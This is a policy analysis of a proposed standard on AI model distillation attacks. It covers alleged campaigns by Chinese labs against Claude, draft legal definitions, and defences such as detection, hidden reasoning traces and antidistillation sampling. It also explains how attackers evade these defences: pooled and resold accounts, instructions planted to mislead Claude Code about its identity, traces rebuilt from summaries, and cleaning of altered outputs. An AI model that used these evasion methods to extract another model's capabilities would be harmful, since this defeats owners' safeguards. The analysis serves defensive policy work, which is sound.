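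In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A team from the food-delivery company Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong reported in February 2026 that it had trained a smaller model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating agents. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*, which drew on dozens of papers from 2024 to 2026, reported that Chinese military and public security bodies use models built partly by distilling Western ones.

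These papers show that distillation happens, but they don't establish that there were covert campaigns. The researchers published their methods, and they used only a few thousand answers, a tiny fraction of the volumes that Anthropic reported. Some of the work may also have been within OpenAI's rules, since its restriction on using its output to develop competing models has exceptions.

It is even harder to establish what the accused companies did with the answers, and the 28.8 million exchanges could have become a very large training set or a small one. Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that developers now commonly use distillation to create synthetic training data. A developer may discard most of what it collects, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with Gemini's answers. Anthropic believes that some of the prompts were meant to produce tasks for reinforcement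 learning, in which case Claude provided the tasks and the student model generated its own solutions.

### How the accused replied

Moonshot's best-known reply came from an employee, Randy Xian, the day after Kratsios's accusation. Xian wrote sarcastically on X that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and argued that copyright does not protect a model's output.

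Xian's timeline omits Fable 5's initial release in June. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July, according to Willison (2026). Moonshot could therefore have queried it for a few days in June as well as the first two weeks of July. Xian is surely right that nobody could train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model like K3 from scratch in that time. But developers usually train on a teacher model's answers near the end of training, and that stage can be short. The dates rule out Fable as the source of most of K3's abilities, but Moonshot could still have used it to improve a nearly finished model.

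The Chinese government first responded directly on 27 July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The ministry made the same point about the short interval between releases and said the accusations "lack any actual evidence". It also argued that American companies had distilled Chinese models, and it promised to defend China's interests against any sanctions.

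American developers do learn from Chinese models, as the ministry said. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The comparison with distillation attacks is weaker than the ministry implied, because K2.5 is an open-weight model and Thinking Machines could use it without false accounts.

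Chinese officials were less absolute in private talks in Chengdu in July than they had been in public. They defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions about the September advisory, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June about Anthropic's letter. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. The companies' silence is not evidence of guilt, but it means that nobody has rebutted the specific claims about accounts and staff.

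### The size of the American lead

Harrigan put the American lead at six to 12 months, while Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum put it at four to six months, down from at least a year. Independent comparisons support a short lead, but not a specific figure. *Two Loops*, published in March 2026 by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described the lead in capabilities as narrow.

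K3 narrowed the gap further in July. It performed within three points of Fable 5 at a much lower cost per task, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but said it consistently beat the other models Moonshot tested. Fable had first appeared five weeks before K3. On general benchmarks, then, the public gap was probably a few months at most, closer to Meserole's estimate than to Harrigan's.

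The gap was wider in cybersecurity. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested K3 and found that it performed significantly below other frontier models. A rival may be only weeks behind on a mathematics test but much further behind at finding software flaws, which matters more for national security. Release dates can also understate a lead, because companies develop and test models for some time before releasing them.

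### How much distillation has closed the gap

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Chan took much the same view in his testimony. He considered the campaigns serious, but argued that distillation can improve a model only so much and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in the Chinese laboratories' papers. CNAS gives more weight to the cumulative effect, arguing that each generation of American models that Chinese developers distil gives them lasting gains, which could matter more as AI begins to speed up its own development. MiniMax, for instance, claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

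These positions are partly compatible. Distillation could account for a large share of the improvement in coding agents, the main target of the campaigns Anthropic described, and much less of the progress in designing and training the underlying models. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the American models' answers and compare the results. DeepSeek ran a similar test using its own R1 as the teacher, but only the accused companies could run it on the disputed data. As Just Security noted, outsiders can hardly measure how much capability a particular campaign added.

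Anthropic has long supported limits on chip exports to China, which gives it an interest in how the Chinese laboratories' progress is explained. In February it argued that their advances "depend in significant part" on American models and so do not show that the limits have failed. That argument would be weaker if the progress came mainly from better engineering.

### Does copying cost 5 to 10% as much?

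Harrigan also claimed that a rival can copy American results for "5 to 10% of the spend". The easiest cost to estimate is that of the answers. Anthropic reported the number of exchanges but not their length, so the table assumes either 1,000 tokens per answer (about 750 words) or 10,000 (closer to a long reasoning trace). It uses Fable 5's list price of $50 per million output tokens, as reported by Fortune. Fable 5 came out after these four campaigns, so its price is only a stand-in for those of earlier Claude models.

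| Accused company | Reported exchanges | Cost at 1,000 tokens each | Cost at 10,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | $7,500 | $75,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | $170,000 | $1.7 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million | $650,000 | $6.5 million |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | $1.44 million | $14.4 million |

At the shorter length, Alibaba's campaign would have produced 28.8 million × 1,000 = 28.8 billion tokens, which would cost $1.44 million at $50 per million tokens. The real bills could be higher, because customers also pay for the text they send, and a coding agent may reread long files at every step. They could be lower, because shared subscriptions can cost much less than the list price. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters the attraction was that a team could pay for a difficult answer once and then train on it repeatedly.

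Even the highest figure in the table, $14.4 million, is small for a company like Moonshot, which raised $2 billion in May 2026. If that figure were 5 to 10% of what an American developer spent on a model, the whole model would have cost only $144 million to $288 million.

But the answers are a small part of what a rival needs. It must also build or obtain a strong base model, hire researchers, run experiments and pay for chips. Distillation does not remove the need for advanced hardware, and Kratsios said that Moonshot had used GB300 servers, which contain some of Nvidia's most advanced chips. If Moonshot had spent its whole $2 billion on K3, which is unlikely, Harrigan's ratio would hold only if an American company had spent $20 billion to $40 billion on the equivalent model. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, 30% of Fable's price, but this does not show how much K3 cost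 to develop, because a selling price also reflects running costs and commercial strategy.

Such comparisons easily go wrong, as with DeepSeek's figures. The NSA, CISA and FBI called its published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of distilled data. By the estimate above, DeepSeek's reported exchanges with Claude would have added at most about $75,000, though it may have paid other American companies too. DeepSeek stated in its V3 technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, a larger omission.

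Harrigan's range is therefore believable as the cost of copying a particular skill into a rival's existing model, and may even be too high. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues trained a capable coding agent this way for about $2,000. No public calculation supports the range as an estimate of the cost of building a competing frontier model.

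## Which conduct and which parties the bill covers

NIST would have to define a distillation attack before it could recommend any defence against one. By Johnson's account, the bill leaves almost all of that definition to the agency, requiring only that it exclude the sharing associated with open models. NIST cannot treat distillation itself as the offence. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call it a "legitimate and useful technique" and use the word "malicious" only for distillation on an industrial scale to take restricted capabilities from American models.

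### Rival meanings of "model extraction"

NIST already defines a related term, *model extraction*. Its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, AI 100-2e2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), treats this as a privacy attack in which someone queries a model to learn its architecture and parameters. Most distillation falls outside that definition because the student's developer neither learns nor needs the teacher's weights. The definition would cover the 2024 research that recovered the final layer of some commercial models, but not the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. If NIST reused its existing term, the standard would miss the campaigns that prompted the bill.

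The same words have a different meaning in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283. There, a "model extraction attack" is the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
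- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build another model.

The model's owner must be a US person. This definition covers distillation well, and *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats the defined term as the House's name for a distillation attack. The drafters were less careful in the bill's opening statement of policy, which gives weights and architectures as examples of what attackers acquire, although distillation yields neither.

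The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a July draft by Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, does not define "distillation attack". It lists "model theft or extraction attacks" among the ways to exploit a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that lets a third party subvert a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. But a customer who opens an account under a false name and asks ordinary questions may exploit no weakness in the model. The draft's definition of a security *incident* fits this case better because it mentions unauthorised extraction of information about a system's "behavior or characteristics", and a million answers contain a lot of such information.

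Warner's bill also refers to the attacks listed in NIST's AI 100-2e2025 "or successor publication". If NIST put its new definition in the next edition, the bill would automatically include it, even though NIST had written it for voluntary guidance. The House Science Committee's H.R. 9363 also lists model extraction as one of seven threats that NIST's AI centre should address. NIST could avoid much confusion by keeping "model extraction" for attacks on weights and architecture and defining distillation attacks separately.

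### Four possible criteria

Attacks and legitimate projects train the student in the same way, so the definition must distinguish them by other criteria. The obvious candidates are a breach of the owner's terms, deception to gain access, the scale of the querying, and its purpose. The table applies these criteria to several cases, the first of which any definition should cover.

| Case | Breach of terms | Deception | Large scale | Purpose is to train another model |
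|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's campaign, as Anthropic described it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A laboratory distils its own model | No | No | Often | Yes |
| A university benchmarks a closed model | Usually not | No | Sometimes | No |
| Muennighoff and colleagues train a student on Gemini's answers | Possibly | No sign of it | No | Yes |
| A developer trains on answers from gpt-oss-20b | No | No | Varies | Yes |
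| A developer buys chat logs from a third party | Not by the buyer | Not by the buyer | Varies | Yes |

A test based on terms of service is the easiest to apply. It permits a laboratory to distil its own model, and it permits anyone to train on answers from gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. However, the NSA, CISA and FBI list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled.

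Each owner writes its own terms. Google restricts the use of its Gemini API to develop competing models, so Muennighoff and colleagues may have broken its rules with a small academic experiment that they documented in full. A company could also enlarge a federal category of attack just by editing its terms of service. H.R. 8283 has this weakness because breaching certain kinds of terms is enough on its own to satisfy its third condition.

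A test based on deception separates open academic projects from covert campaigns much better, and it matches what the companies complain about. But some researchers have good reasons to use fake accounts. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics wanted to pose as job-seekers and employers to test hiring websites for discrimination, and in 2020 a federal judge concluded that breaking the sites' terms in this way was not a crime under the main federal hacking law. A deception test would also not cover a competitor that trains on a model's answers under its own name.

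NIST would also have to specify who must be deceived. According to the advisory, MiniMax inserted instructions meant to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. Tricking the model in this way is different from lying to Anthropic about who holds the account.

The number of exchanges is a poor criterion by itself. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, fewer than the 200,000 that Ye and colleagues collected from GPT-5-Chat for a published study. Any threshold low enough to cover the exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would also cover the study. A high threshold would be easy to evade, since a developer could divide its requests among several companies' models, or among resellers that nobody has linked to one another.

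The purpose of the queries comes closest to what makes distillation harmful to a model's owner, but the owner can't observe it. H.R. 8283 would let officials infer it from the totality of the circumstances, including the volume and pattern of queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and whether their timing matches another model's development. Benchmarking can produce most of these signs too. A benchmark sends thousands of similar prompts about one skill, and a laboratory that compares its new model with its rivals' will run the tests shortly before a release. Coordinated accounts are the strongest evidence of distillation, because an honest tester rarely needs hundreds of them.

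The best definition would probably require that the developer gained access by deception or by getting around a restriction, and that it did so to train another model. Scale would then be evidence of purpose. This definition would not cover a competitor that openly breaks the owner's terms, but the owner knows who that competitor is and can close its account or sue it for breach of contract. Maldonado defines the problem more narrowly, as systematic extraction from a frontier model to train a competing one. Limiting the definition to competing models would protect more research, but it would also exclude a military agency that distils a model only for its own use.

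Purchased chat logs are hard to classify under any of these tests. A reseller could keep its customers' conversations and sell them in bulk, which would give a developer much the same training data without a distillation campaign in the usual sense. The buyer never opened an account, so it accepted no terms and deceived nobody. All three conditions in H.R. 8283 concern querying, and the buyer makes no queries. The people who asked the questions may have only wanted help with their homework. Buying logs is less useful than running a campaign because the buyer can't choose the prompts, and Gudibande and colleagues got much better results from targeted questions than from users' posted conversations.

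### Research and open-source work

The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that published Maldonado's article, accepts that industrial-scale extraction needs a legal response but warns that a badly drafted law could criminalise standard academic benchmarking. It also worries that American developers could lose the use of distillation while foreign ones continue "with impunity".

The standard would affect researchers mainly through companies' monitoring, because a voluntary standard can't make anything a crime. If NIST lists repetitive prompts, high volume and a focus on reasoning as warning signs, a company that follows the guidance may suspend a doctoral student who is running a benchmark. The student could not appeal to NIST. Companies might also cite the standard when they refuse access to a researcher whose findings they expect to dislike.

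Supporters of H.R. 8283 think its drafters have already dealt with the objection. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill in June and sees distillation as a way around chip export controls, points out that the bill separates owner-approved distillation from attacks. The House text excludes training that complies with the owner's terms, falls within a permitted exception or has the owner's express authorisation. It also protects services that help people in countries of concern reach the internet for free expression, as long as that is all they do.

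This safe harbour is narrow because nearly all of it depends on the owner's permission. A researcher who wants to test whether a model's safeguards survive distillation may never get that permission. Maldonado wants a narrower definition, stronger standards of evidence and protection for legitimate research. NIST could provide some of this by exempting people who both use accounts in their own names and publish their methods. Publication alone would be too loose a test, since the Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who trained an Alibaba model on o1's answers also published what they did.

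Open-weight models raise a further problem. If a Chinese developer distils Claude through false accounts and publishes the resulting model's weights, an American start-up could train its own model on that model's answers, as the licence allows, and some of what it gained would have come originally from Claude. H.R. 8283 would probably not reach the start-up, because it covers only closed models and the start-up never queried one. But a looser definition, covering any model that benefits from a distillation attack, would leave many American companies unsure whether the rules applied to them. Thinking Machines, for example, used Kimi K2.5 to generate training data, and the US agencies say Moonshot had trained the K2 model on GPT-4o's answers. NIST could settle this in a sentence, which should limit the definition to the developer that obtained the closed model's answers and anyone who knowingly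 helped it.

### The objection about training data

American AI companies trained their own models on books, articles and pictures without their creators' consent, and critics question why the government should now protect those companies from the same treatment. In both cases, a developer takes material that somebody else paid to produce, ignores that party's wishes and builds a product that may compete with it. Johnson, reporting on the accusations against Moonshot, called the question of who ultimately owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

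The government's position is also awkward. In September 2026 the Justice Department backed OpenAI in its copyright dispute with The New York Times, as Lau and colleagues reported. That same month the FBI, which is part of the department, joined the NSA and CISA in condemning Chinese companies for training on OpenAI's outputs. Existing intellectual property law also gives the AI companies little help. US copyright requires a human author, so it is a weak basis for claiming a model's answers. The Center for Data Innovation argues that outputs are not trade secrets either, and it is difficult for companies to call them secret when they sell them to millions of customers.

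The usual reply is that copyright and disguised access are separate questions. Copyright law governs whether a developer may copy a work for training, while a rule against false accounts governs how the developer obtains the material, whoever owns it. A federal judge made a similar distinction in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), holding that training Claude on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

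That reply works only if NIST makes deception part of the definition. If breaking the terms of service is enough, the AI companies can no longer draw that distinction, because many websites also have terms that forbid collecting their text to train models. Reddit sued Anthropic on this basis in 2025, alleging breach of contract rather than copyright infringement and accusing Anthropic of continuing to collect posts after saying it had stopped. Anthropic disputes the claims. A government standard would be hard to defend on principle if it treated a breach of Anthropic's terms as an attack but a breach of Reddit's as a private dispute.

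### Four countries or five

Some summaries of the bill add Cuba to the four countries of concern that Johnson lists. Johnson's list is better evidence because he had the bill itself. However, he linked to a 6 October draft, and the sponsors could have changed the list before introducing the bill. The introduced text is the authoritative version.

Both versions would have precedents in federal law, as the table shows.

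| Law or rule | Countries | Includes Cuba? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Defense Act, according to Johnson | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | No |
| "Covered nations" in defence procurement law, reused in the 2024 law on TikTok | The same four | No |
| CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | The same four, and others that officials may add | Not by name |
| Commerce Department's "foreign adversaries", first listed in 2021 | The same four, Cuba and the Maduro government in Venezuela | Yes |
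| Justice Department's 2025 rule on bulk personal data | The same four, Cuba and Venezuela | Yes |
| H.R. 8283, as introduced | China and Russia, and others that the State Department may add | Only if designated |

Under H.R. 8283, the State Department could add only countries in Country Group D:5, the export-control list of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes Cuba, Iran and North Korea. The bill also defines China to include Hong Kong and Macau. NIST would need to settle that point if the AI Cyber Defense Act does not.

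The phrase "foreign adversary" means four countries in the TikTok law but six governments in the Commerce Department's rule, so it doesn't settle which parties are covered. The House Science Committee uses the phrase in H.R. 9363 to limit which companies can make voluntary agreements with NIST's AI centre. If Congress passed both H.R. 9363 and the AI Cyber Defense Act, NIST might have to work from two lists.

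Leaving Cuba out would make little practical difference, because US sanctions already restrict what American companies can sell there. NIST's director could also designate a particular Cuban organisation.

### Who counts as an entity of concern

The headquarters test is straightforward for the companies that the US agencies named. It also works better than a test based on where a company is registered, because Alibaba Group's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou. A smaller developer could still avoid the test by moving its official headquarters to Singapore and keeping its engineers in Beijing. H.R. 8283 addresses some of this by also covering any foreign company that is located in a country of concern or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

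A foreign organisation also qualifies if a company in one of the four countries directs it, but Johnson doesn't report how much influence amounts to direction. NIST faced a similar problem in its 2023 rule for companies that receive CHIPS Act subsidies, and used a 25% ownership threshold to help decide when a foreign government or company is in control. This threshold is easy to check, but it doesn't help when a supplier has no shared ownership with the company.

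A reseller in Singapore might buy Claude accounts in bulk and sell access to Chinese developers. The NSA, CISA and FBI call such proxies "transfer stations". The reseller's headquarters are outside the four countries, and filling orders for Chinese customers does not normally mean operating under their direction. If the reseller is independent, it probably fails both tests, and the bill would cover it only if NIST's director designated it.

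H.R. 8283 defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as any foreign entity that knowingly supplies entities of concern with accounts that the model owner's location rules deny them. As introduced, however, the bill tells the State Department to determine only which *entities of concern* are such providers. An independent reseller in Singapore might therefore meet the definition but fall outside the assessment, unless officials decided that it was carrying out extraction attacks itself. It would then be an entity of concern wherever it was based, because the bill puts any foreign attacker in that category.

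A Chinese company's American subsidiary may fall outside both bills' definitions, even if its parent is plainly an entity of concern and gives it direct orders from Hangzhou or Beijing. The bills apply these tests only to foreign persons and organisations, and US law often treats a company incorporated in Delaware as a US person whoever owns it. The parent would still be responsible if it used the subsidiary's account to collect training data. Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so its rule may be stricter than the federal definition. NIST could close the gap by advising companies to check who ultimately owns a customer.

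### What designation would change

Johnson reports no penalty for a person or organisation that NIST's director designates, no standard of proof for the designation and no way to challenge it. American companies could still sell to a designated organisation unless another law prohibited it.

The name would also do little to reveal a hidden attacker, because a developer that has opened 25,000 accounts under false identities will not use its real name to open another. Monitoring systems have to look for coordinated behaviour, and would look for the same signs whether the operator was in Beijing, Paris or California.

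Designation would be more useful against middlemen. A reseller has to advertise, take payments and buy access in bulk, often from cloud companies that want to know who their customers are. If American providers checked new business customers against a NIST list, a designated reseller would have to find new suppliers or set up a new company. It could do either fairly quickly, so NIST would need to keep the list current. Closing the business would require help from the government where it operates. Just Security makes this point about access networks outside China, and notes that in April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

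NIST would also have to decide whom to name. It has no investigators to trace accounts, so it would depend on the intelligence agencies and on AI companies that have a commercial interest in the result. The September advisory, which includes an open-weight model and dates that do not fit, shows how errors could get through. An error in a designation would be more serious than an embarrassing error in an advisory, because it could cut off a legitimate Singapore software company from every major American model.

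## Defences that a standard could recommend

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI ask American AI companies to take three actions immediately:

- Detect unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and respond to them.
- Subtly alter the answers that suspected attackers receive, so that the data is worth less to them.
- Share intelligence, so that model owners, cloud platforms and API resellers can piece together a campaign that each of them sees only in part.

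A NIST standard could add ways to measure whether a defence works, how many honest customers it affects and what kind of attacker it can withstand. Companies have published few such measurements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, a post of 12 October 2026, gives the most encouraging figure, citing early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Even a cut that large may leave enough to train on. Applied to the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba campaign, it would have left between 288,000 and 2.88 million, more than the 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. The figure also measures only the data collected, not how much worse the resulting student models are, and an owner cannot count data taken through accounts it has not found.

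### Identity checks and regional limits

A model's owner can refuse customers in some countries and ask the rest to prove who they are, with anything from a phone number to company registration papers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) recommends stronger checks to expose fraudulent registrations, shared credentials and account rotation.

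Regional limits are easy to get around. In February, Anthropic reported roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That count leaves out the attempts the limits stopped, so it isn't evidence that they are useless. Their main effect is probably to raise attackers' costs. If a check had added $20 to the price of a false account, the almost 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign would have cost about $500,000 more, a noticeable addition to the estimated $1.4 million to $14.4 million cost of the answers. A check that a forger could pass for $1 would have added only about $25,000.

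Resale is the main weakness of customer checks. A reseller can be a real company that passes every check honestly, then sells access to someone who would fail. Real employees can also pass the checks. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies singled out StepFun for accessing models through pools of employee accounts and balancing the load between them.

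Identity checks delay honest customers and reduce their privacy, and some people have no document that an American company will accept. A model's owner can spare most customers by asking for proof of identity only when they want to send a large volume of requests. NIST already publishes digital identity guidelines with graded levels of assurance, which it could adapt by matching stricter checks to higher usage limits.

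### Detection from accounts and prompts

The advisory recommends watching for subscribers who use far more than their plan would suggest, new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large business. SecureWorld reports that the advisory also lists accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

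Most of these signs have innocent explanations. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes attackers who ask a model to show its reasoning, improve a reasoning trace they supply, or explain how it graded an answer. According to the brief, people also use each method for benign reasons, which makes detection "a significant technical challenge". A company that builds marking software for schools might do all three. eSecurity Planet notes that high-volume business work can also produce the same signals as an attack, so high volume alone is weak evidence of one.

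Even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest customers if attackers are rare. Suppose an owner has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It will flag 900 malicious accounts and 9,999 honest ones, so about 92% of its flags will be wrong. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

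| Invented case, with 10 million accounts | Attackers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 malicious accounts, 0.1% false alarms | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| The same, with 0.01% false alarms | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 25,000 malicious accounts, 0.1% false alarms | 22,500 | 9,975 | 69% |
| The first case, plus a second check that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers | 810 | 100 | 89% |

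The second check helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first detector's. A law firm that sends 50,000 similar prompts would be flagged by tests for both volume and repetition, so combining those two tests would clear few honest firms. A payment card also used by a dozen banned accounts is better evidence because it has little to do with how the customer uses the model.

The third row shows that large campaigns are easier to flag reliably if the detector still catches 90% of the accounts. That rate may be optimistic, because an owner might have to judge linked accounts together to notice a campaign as thinly spread as the one attributed to Alibaba. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) call this a batch-level defence and consider it a very important area for future work. They infer from public reports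 that companies so far detect such groups only in hindsight. Real-time detection is hard because the attacker spreads requests over many accounts and locations. An effective batch-level defence would also help against developers who use a closed model to grade their own model's answers, which hiding the reasoning traces would not prevent.

NIST could standardise how companies measure detection, including the share of flags that turn out to be wrong and how long an honest customer waits to get an account back. The detection thresholds should probably stay private, because an attacker who knew them could keep every account just below them.

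### Hiding or summarising reasoning traces

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give API customers a summary of a model's reasoning and hide the full trace, partly to hinder distillation. Hiding the trace also makes it harder for honest customers to check the model's work. If a programmer's agent breaks something, the summary may omit the step where the agent went wrong.

Summaries protect less than they seem to. Javaheri and colleagues at Oxford and Tübingen point out that earlier studies tested students immediately after distillation, whereas a capable developer would normally go on to reinforcement learning. They used an open 14-billion-parameter teacher, whose full traces they could see, and trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, one on the full traces and the other on approximate traces reconstructed from summaries. The copy trained on reconstructed traces did worse at first,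 but after reinforcement learning the two performed essentially the same on the harder mathematics tests, and both did better than a model that had skipped distillation.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the summaries that each company's API returns. They also had full traces for the Claude and GPT models, obtained through a separate security flaw. Student models trained on reconstructed traces again performed about as well as those trained on the originals. The researchers disclosed the results to all three companies, which approved publication.

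The explanation is that distillation and reinforcement learning improve different things. The researchers measured how often a model solved a problem on its first attempt and how often it solved it at least once in many attempts, which is a rough ceiling on what the model can do. Reinforcement learning was better at raising the first figure, and distillation was better at raising the second. A reconstructed trace can therefore be rather poor and still help the student, because it only has to show a route that the student would otherwise almost never find. Reinforcement learning can then make that route reliable.

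In experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone usually beat distillation alone, the reverse of what DeepSeek found with R1. The difference may come from the teachers, since R1 is far larger than the 14-billion-parameter teacher in these experiments. Using both methods gave the best results, so a rival still has reason to distil.

The study is limited because no student that went through both stages had more than 3 billion parameters and every test was in mathematics. A summary of a day-long programming job may lose details that a summary of an algebra problem keeps. But Nie and colleagues' result with written solutions also suggests that it is hard to make answers useless for training while keeping them useful.

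Summaries still make an attacker do extra work, and they reduce the risk that a model will reveal a memorised password in its reasoning. NIST could reasonably include them as a basic precaution because the leading companies already use them, but it should not present them as enough to stop distillation.

### Altering answers so that they train badly

A model's owner can also change the answers themselves. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, presents the best-known method, in which the teacher model selects each word partly by how much it would harm a student model trained on it.

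The owner does not know what the student will be, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. It first works out which small change to the proxy's weights would make the proxy worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics, and saves a copy with that change. Whenever the teacher is about to write a token x, the owner compares the probabilities that the two versions of the proxy give it:

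Δ(x) = [ln p_worse(x) − ln p_proxy(x)] / ε

Here ε is the size of the change to the weights. If the worse version gives x a higher probability than the original does, Δ is positive, and training on x would tend to push a student in the harmful direction. The teacher then picks its next token with a probability proportional to

p_teacher(x)^(1/τ) × e^(λΔ(x))

In this formula, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0, the teacher generates text as usual. Suppose τ = 1 and the teacher gives three possible words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If λΔ is 1 for the second word and 0 for the others, the probabilities become roughly 0.52, 0.40 and 0.07, so the second word is about twice as likely as before. Each token requires two extra runs of the proxy, which takes little compute if the proxy is much smaller than the teacher.

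The researchers tested this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen proxy and a Llama student of similar size. In one comparison, the teacher still answered 70% of questions correctly, but its traces left the student worse than if it had not trained on them. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. The proxy and the student came from different model families, so the owner did not need to guess the student's design.

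The teacher's loss of accuracy is still a serious problem. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports a trade-off of roughly a 40% fall in the student's accuracy for a 20% fall in the teacher's. Few customers would keep paying for a model that much worse.

The student's loss may also be easy to undo. Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, reran the experiment with the same models and 5,231 school mathematics questions, but with a more determined attacker. Simple cleaning of the collected text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. When the attacker could also send twice as many queries as there were questions, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest of the five settings. With enough queries and access to an optional API feature, it recovered almost completely at all five. Some companies offer this feature,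 but Anthropic has removed it from recent Claude models. A loss that an owner measures as 40% in the laboratory could therefore be only a few percent in practice.

Training the student further with reinforcement learning also weakened the method. Javaheri and colleagues applied the method at three strengths to a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters and trained a student with 0.5 billion. The two milder settings cut the teacher's performance by 10% and 30%, and after reinforcement learning their students did almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but it also cut the teacher's performance by 86%.

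Rewriting finished traces has given better results. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a second model rewrite each trace while keeping the final answer correct. They tried many rewriting instructions and kept those that most harmed a set of test student models. With the best instructions, students scored below 20% on two mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy fell by as much as 61.3% compared with training on the original traces. Paraphrasing the traces before training made the students even worse.

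The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on one benchmark and 22% on the other. A frontier company should not expect the same gain, because the rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, was about 17 times the size of the 7-billion-parameter teacher and corrected its mistakes. The owner of the best available model has no stronger model to do this, and would have to pay for a second model to process every altered answer. Ma and colleagues measured the students after ordinary training on the traces, without the reinforcement learning that undid the milder forms of antidistillation sampling. Trace rewriting is promising, but it remains unproven until someone tests it against that reinforcement learning.

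Refusing to answer is a blunter alternative that works in narrow fields. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity queries, and they reportedly foiled a rival developer's attempt to improve its own model's hacking skills, according to Javaheri and colleagues. Legitimate security researchers also lose that help, but they can at least see that the model has refused.

### The dispute over secret changes

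The advisory's second action would apply only to suspected attackers, which spares most customers the loss of quality. The agencies suggest giving suspected attackers shallower reasoning, different but still correct reasoning paths, and variations in style, according to SecureWorld. The model's owner would not tell the account holder about these changes, but would tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators about any that affected them.

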